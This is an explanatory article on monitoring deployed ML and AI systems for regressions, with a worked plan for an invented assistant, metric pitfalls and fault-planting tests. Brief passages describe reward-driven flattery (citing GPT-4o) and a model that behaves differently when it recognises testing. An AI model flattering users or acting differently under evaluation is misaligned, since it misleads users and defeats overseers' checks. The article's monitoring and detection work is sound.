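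Acting on a harmful model's predictions can also make the model look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that used to give radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients. To reduce overtreatment, it now gives radiotherapy only to those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter expected survival, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most, and their short survival then matches the model's prediction.

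In an invented example with two equal groups, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survive six months before the model is introduced. Afterwards, the figures are 60% and 20%. Overall survival has fallen from 50% to 40%, but the model's AUC has risen from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

In the simplified setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, a rising AUC would mean that patients benefited if the hospital had previously treated nobody. In the same setting, they show that a model whose predicted risks match the outcomes both before and after deployment can't have changed any outcomes, so it was useless for deciding on treatment. A hospital therefore can't decide whether to keep a model from its accuracy alone. It also needs to know how it treated patients before, and whether they now do better.

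### When the monitored metric becomes a training target

A metric usually measures quality with some error, so it can be written as $M=Q+B$, where $Q$ is the quality people want and $B$ is everything else that moves the score. If nobody trains on $M$, a change in it is some evidence of a change in $Q$. Once an update rule rewards $M$, it also rewards any change that raises $B$ by more than it lowers $Q$. For example, an update that lowers $Q$ by one point and raises $B$ by three points through flattery raises $M$ by two points. The thumbs-up reward in GPT-4o may have worked this way.

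When a system is trained on the metric used to monitor it, that metric can keep rising throughout a regression. Choosing releases by their score on a metric has a similar but weaker effect, even if the metric never enters the training code. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of monitoring research, distinguishes ordinary performance monitoring from checking that a system meets its goals independently of the metrics used to train it. The second requires a measure that developers keep out of both training and release decisions, and it still fails if that measure shares the training metric's biases. For example, if one language model scores outputs during training, a second model used as a judge may reward flattery just as much.

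A model that recognises when someone is testing it may also behave differently in tests than in use.

### What a frozen reference costs

A frozen reference solves several of these problems because it can't absorb a lasting change, drift a little each week or learn from corrupted labels. It can also take over if the adaptive system fails. Han and colleagues blended the adapter's forecasts with the frozen model's, giving more weight to whichever had been more accurate so far. With delayed labels, the blend's error was never more than 18% above the frozen model's, whereas the adapter alone reached 36 times the frozen model's error on one weather run.

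Running a frozen copy alongside the adapting model costs more than running one model, although an operator can send the copy only a sample of requests. The operator also needs labels to judge the copy's answers. The copy stays frozen only if the software around it also stays unchanged.

Scoring the live model and its frozen copy on the same patients isn't a fair comparison when predictions affect outcomes. The outcomes reflect what doctors did after seeing the live model's predictions, so if only the live model flags a patient and doctors then save that patient, the frozen copy is credited with a correct prediction.

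The frozen reference copy also becomes outdated. Suppose it and the adaptive system both start at 90% accuracy, and a year later, after the world has changed, the copy scores 84% and the adaptive system 86%. The comparison correctly shows that adapting gained two points, but users still get accuracy four points lower than at the start. A team therefore needs a minimum acceptable score as well as a comparison. A fixed set of test cases becomes outdated in a different way, because scores on it may hold steady while live requests become less like the test cases.

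Replacing the reference periodically keeps it relevant, but each replacement moves the baseline. With a tolerance of 0.5 points, weekly replacement allows an undetected loss of up to 26 points a year, and quarterly replacement allows about two. The team can track the total loss by running the outgoing and incoming references on the same cases at each replacement and adding up the differences. This total is approximate because each difference has sampling error and is measured on cases from a different week or quarter.

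## How do the methods combine into a working monitoring plan?

Before a release, a team has to decide what to measure, how large a drop in performance to accept, and what to do if it finds one. Participants in workshops described by Rao and colleagues wanted agreed thresholds for action and said it was unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly.

Take an invented assistant that answers one million requests a day. Its developers retrain it every week, each time with slightly different weights on the rewards. Their plan might look like this:

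| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Quality to protect | The share of answers that an expert would mark as correct |
| Slices | Ten types of task that together cover all requests |
| Tolerated loss | Half a point overall, 3 points in any slice |
| Frozen reference | The version from the start of the quarter, with its system prompt and serving software |
| Release test | 500 cases per slice, answered by the new version, last week's version and the frozen reference |
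| Canary release | 5% of traffic for two days |
| Human-checked sample | 100 live answers per slice per day, and as many again from the canary |
| False-alarm budget | One false alarm every 100 days across the ten slice monitors |
| Rollback rule | A confirmed fall beyond the tolerance sends all traffic back to last week's version, whatever the other metrics show |

If 10% of answers flip each week, a harmless update will fail the release test in at least one slice about one week in six. The team therefore retests any failed slice on 500 new cases before blocking the update.

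Some failures shouldn't have this kind of tolerance. Abbas and colleagues suggest giving each severe failure, such as disclosing private data, a fixed probability limit that applies however well the system performs elsewhere. They want the limit to hold for every affected group as well as on average. They also argue that the operator shouldn't set these limits alone, because looser limits make its product look safer.

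### One regression, layer by layer

In one week's update, the developers give user approval slightly more weight in the reward and add a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers. The new version approves of users' work too readily. Accuracy falls from 90% to 80% in the slice where users ask the assistant to check their writing or calculations, which is 2% of requests. Small gains elsewhere keep overall accuracy at 90%.

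| Day | Layer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Checks inside training | No alarm, because the program applies the new reward correctly |
| Tuesday | Release test | No alarm, because the slice falls by only 1 point |
| Wednesday and Thursday | User ratings in the canary release | No alarm, because approval rises |
| Thursday | Human-checked answers from the canary release | About an even chance of detection |
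| Friday | Live monitor on the slice | Alarm about 14 hours after full release, on average |
| Any day | Live monitors on overall accuracy and on inputs | No alarm, because neither has changed |

The release test misses the regression because its cases are unrealistic. In live use, 30% of submitted work contains a mistake, and the new version overlooks a third of those mistakes. The engineers who wrote the test put mistakes in only 3% of the cases, so the same fault produces only 5 wrong answers out of 500. Comparing the new version with the frozen reference on these cases doesn't help either. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on a fresh set of cases as well as a permanent one. With 500 recent live requests of this type, the score on this slice would have fallen by about 10 points, and the team would almost certainly have blocked the update on Tuesday.

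By Thursday evening, people have checked 200 answers from each version in the slice. After a correction for testing ten slices, a sample of this size gives about a 50% chance of detecting the fall. If both versions had answered the same 200 requests, the chance would be over 80%.

The live monitor is a CUSUM. To stay within the false-alarm budget, each of the ten monitors can average one false alarm every 1,000 days, or every 100,000 checked answers. At that setting, it needs about 260 answers to detect this drop. The team starts the monitor during the canary release, so it already has 200 answers by Friday morning. Before the alarm, about 1,400 people get a wrong answer they would otherwise not have received. If the monitor had started from zero on Friday, the alarm would have taken 2.6 days, and about 5,400 people would have been affected.

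A monitor designed to detect a 3-point fall would take about 25 days to do so. No version stays in use that long, so a monitor that restarts with each release would rarely raise an alarm. The frozen reference is better suited to such losses. A loss of 0.1 points a week in every slice adds up to 1.3 points after 13 weeks. The release test's 5,000 cases would detect that about 80% of the time if 10% of answers had flipped since the start of the quarter.

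### Which method suits which fault?

Other faults would trigger different layers:

| Fault | Most likely to catch it | Most likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation error in training | Training invariants, or comparison with a second computation | The loss curve |
| Reward change | Human-checked slices, scored on a quality that the reward leaves out | The reward curve, and A/B tests of user approval |
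| Serving fault | Quality tests sent through the live servers, with results split by server type | Tests of the same model on a separate, working server |
| Prompt change | Case-by-case comparison of the old and new prompts in the complete product | Checks inside training, and tests through an API that doesn't use the prompt |
| Slow drift | Comparison with a frozen reference on recent cases | Comparison with last week's version |

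These matches are based on how each method works and on individual incidents, because nobody has compared all the methods on all five faults. Most of the methods in the right-hand column are already in place and take few resources to run, so it is tempting to rely on them.

### What to do when an alarm goes off

An alarm doesn't identify its cause. In their survey of monitoring research, Leest and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose data suddenly show fewer visits from younger users. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily changed the mix of visitors, engineers should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger people shop, the model needs retraining. If the data pipeline is broken, it needs repair.

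The invented team first limits the harm by sending requests in the affected slice to last week's version while it investigates. If the alarm is false, some users have had a week-old assistant for a few hours, which makes little difference to them. Anthropic reasoned similarly in September 2025, when it reversed the change behind its compiler fault for Sonnet 4 even though its engineers could not reproduce the bug on that model.

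Next, the team confirms the fall on new data, because it tends to look larger than it is in the answers that set off the alarm. Both versions answer 300 new requests from the slice, and reviewers mark the answers without knowing which version wrote them. Marking all 600 answers at three minutes each takes 30 hours, or about three hours for a team of eleven. A real fall of 10 points would show clearly, and under the rollback rule all traffic would then go back to last week's version.

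The search for the cause starts with a list of everything that changed. Suppose that week's update also included new training data and a new version of the serving software. Engineers can reverse the prompt or the serving software in minutes, so they try those first. They change one thing at a time and score the slice after each change. Testing the reward and the prompt together gives these results:

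| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old reward | 90% | 89% |
| New reward | 89% | 80% |

Restoring either the old prompt or the old reward brings accuracy back to 89%, so an engineer who tries only the prompt will blame the prompt. Adding either change alone to last week's version lowers accuracy by only one point, so both would have passed separate tests. Only the full table shows that the drop comes from combining the two changes.

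Four changes have 16 possible combinations. Only the reward and the training data affect the model's weights, and the team already has the old and new models, so it needs two more training runs to test all 16.

The team should also keep conversations with the faulty version out of next week's training data. Otherwise, the next version could learn the same habit from users' approval of wrong answers, much as mentions of goblins spread through OpenAI's fine-tuning data.

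In a 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues found that automated responses consist mainly of retraining and of guardrails, which block or edit prohibited content. Neither would help here, because retraining would use the same reward and guardrails wouldn't catch mistaken praise, which isn't prohibited. Naveed and colleagues call for a catalogue that matches causes to responses, such as rolling back a release, rerouting traffic or isolating a data source. They recommend that software first suggest a response, then carry it out with human approval, and act alone only after people have shown that its choices are correct.

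### What organisations do, and how well it works

Few organisations seem to have a plan this complete. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations, mostly in banking, financial technology and e-commerce. Participants in six of the groups said they recorded statistics about predictions, such as the share of positive ones. Only one group had defined slices, such as heavy users, although three recorded details, such as device type, that could be used to separate cases. The researchers avoided prompting participants with examples, so some teams may record more than they mentioned.

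Participants in four sessions tracked outcomes such as sales or customer satisfaction. They found it hard to link a change in these figures to a particular model update because the effects were small and both the system and the market kept changing. The paper also cites a survey in which 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tools or custom-built ones. That figure is hard to interpret because custom-built tools may be very good.

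The 2026 review suggests that monitoring tools are also incomplete. It divides a system into data preparation, the model, the steps an agent takes, the servers, and the application around them. None of its 94 sources covered all five, and only eight covered four. Software usually handles detection and alerts, while people still do most of the setup and diagnosis. Finding the cause of a fault was the most frequently reported difficulty, appearing in 31 sources. Naveed and colleagues' earlier review of 136 papers also found few automated solutions that teams could adapt to their own needs.

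The 2026 review found especially little evidence that monitoring works for generative AI, such as chatbots. Of the 50 sources on generative AI, 33 were websites for monitoring tools. One vendor claims on its website that customers resolve incidents 20% to 30% faster, but it reports no formal evaluation. Because the review counts publications, it can't show how common each practice is. Companies may also have good internal results they haven't published.

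### Testing the monitor with planted faults

A team can test its monitor by planting faults and counting how many it misses. Benslama (2026), in *ARGUS*, did this for software that checks particle detectors. Benslama corrupted clean signals from a simulated detector with eight kinds of fault at various severities, some deliberately too mild to detect. Fixed rules caught 33.2% of the 2,720 faulty records, and a learned monitor caught 53.9%. Neither raised a false alarm on 80 clean records, though with so few records the true rate could still be almost 4%.

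The breakdown by fault is more informative than the totals, which depend on how many mild faults the tester includes. The rules missed four kinds of fault, however severe, because they didn't check the quantities that those faults changed. But they did better than the learned monitor on faults that shifted a channel's calibration, because they read the calibration directly. Benslama therefore keeps the two results separate and treats disagreements as cases for people to inspect.

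The hypothetical team could plant faults in a copy of its traffic, so no user receives a bad answer. It could send 1% of requests to a weaker model, delete the conversation history after an hour of inactivity, or use a model trained with far too much weight on approval. It should vary the severity, combine some faults, and include weeks with no fault to measure false alarms. Reviewers shouldn't know which weeks contain faults.

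A faster test changes some "right" marks to "wrong" in the records. A program can repeat this thousands of times to check the statistics, but this can't show whether reviewers would notice a flattering answer. Tests with real answers are slower, so fewer can be run. Even if the monitor catches all 20 planted faults of one kind, its true miss rate for that kind could be as high as 14%. The result also applies only to the kinds of fault that were planted.

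### Cost, alarm fatigue and privacy

Human checking is probably the largest new expense in this plan. Reviewers check 9,000 live answers a week, including those from the canary release. At three minutes each, that takes 450 hours, the work of about eleven full-time staff. Halving the sample would halve those hours, but the alarm in the example would come about three days after full release, and extra wrong answers would rise from 1,400 to about 6,000. A team with less money could keep the full sample only for the slices where errors do the most harm. Rao and colleagues report that cost leads some organisations to avoid monitoring altogether.

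False alarms also use up staff time, and people who receive too many start to ignore alarms. Suppose real regressions of this size happen twice a year. With one false alarm every 100 days, about a third of alarms are real. If each of the ten monitors instead raised a false alarm every 100 days, only about 5% of alarms would be real, and the team would detect the regression just half a day sooner.

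Benslama's software can also wait until a problem persists before it sends an alert, and it doesn't send another unless the problem goes away and comes back. Leest and colleagues report in their survey that engineers often keep the reasons for a threshold in chat messages or personal notes, so if they leave, nobody knows whether the threshold is safe to change.

Human checking also means strangers read users' conversations. This plan samples about 0.1% of requests, and the team can remove names, limit access and delete the text after scoring it. Rao and colleagues note that even timestamps and activity records can help someone identify a user, and the risk is greater in a small slice. Asking for consent is fairer to users, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. People who ask about their health or debts may refuse most often, so the sample could miss a regression that mainly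 affects them.
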